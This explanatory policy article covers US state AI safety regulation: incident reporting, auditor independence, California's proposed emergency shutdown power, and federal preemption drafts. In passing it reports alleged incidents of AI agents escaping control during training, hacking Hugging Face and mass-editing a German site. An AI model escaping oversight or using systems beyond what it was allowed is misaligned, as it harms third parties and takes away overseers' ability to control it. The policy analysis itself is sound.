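The states have therefore published no incident totals yet, and the available figures come from other sources. ABC Color reports that four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents on the German site between May 11 and July 2. The figures in California's lawsuit cover only OpenAI's losses of control. Because these figures measure different things, they cannot support an estimate of how often such incidents happen across the industry.

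The agencies probably have enough people to read what they receive. If five large developers each send a summary every quarter, a state office gets 20 a year. Checking the summaries is harder because the office has no right to see the full assessments behind them. California's Office of Emergency Services also spends most of its time on fires, floods and earthquakes. The EU, by contrast, has broad powers but needs many skilled people to use them, and its AI Office sent requests to more than 30 companies in its first month. Bank regulators also had wide powers and plenty of information before 2008, but often acted late.

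Outside auditors could supply some of the missing expertise. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organizations to assess models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). An auditor that depends on developers for access may go easy on them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The governor's advisers suggest the state itself consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

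### California's proposed shutdown power

The advisers also want the state to be able to order a developer to halt a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the company could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and lift the order once it had passed. This would be the first real intervention right in either state's AI law.

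A state order would help most when a company refuses to act or cannot, and much less in a fast-moving incident. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes an alleged escape during training on September 20, 2026. OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. A state order would probably not have arrived sooner. The advisers' proposal that developers show they can shut down their own models would help more in such a case.

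Other recommendations would let the state limit the use of AI to design AI, and would make developers disclose how much compute they spend on automating AI development, which would give outsiders some evidence on an indicator that only the companies can now observe. None of the recommendations is binding. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom wants lawmakers to pass the bills within 30 days, before he leaves office. The Legislature returns on December 7.

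### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law that does so. An executive order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Such an order can pressure states but can't repeal their laws. The Justice Department also has a task force that challenges state AI laws in court. Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* reports that the department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law and that 36 attorneys general oppose any broad federal preemption.

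Two drafts in Congress would replace state laws with federal oversight. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A House draft from June 2026 would stop states from regulating how companies build AI systems. According to *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), the House draft would also require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

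If Congress passed the House draft, the states could lose their incident reports, but an outside auditor would gain much more access than either state has now. How well this worked would depend on who chose the auditors and who read their findings. The audits and the broadest limits on the states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, it is still unclear what they will do about AI, and the states may move faster.
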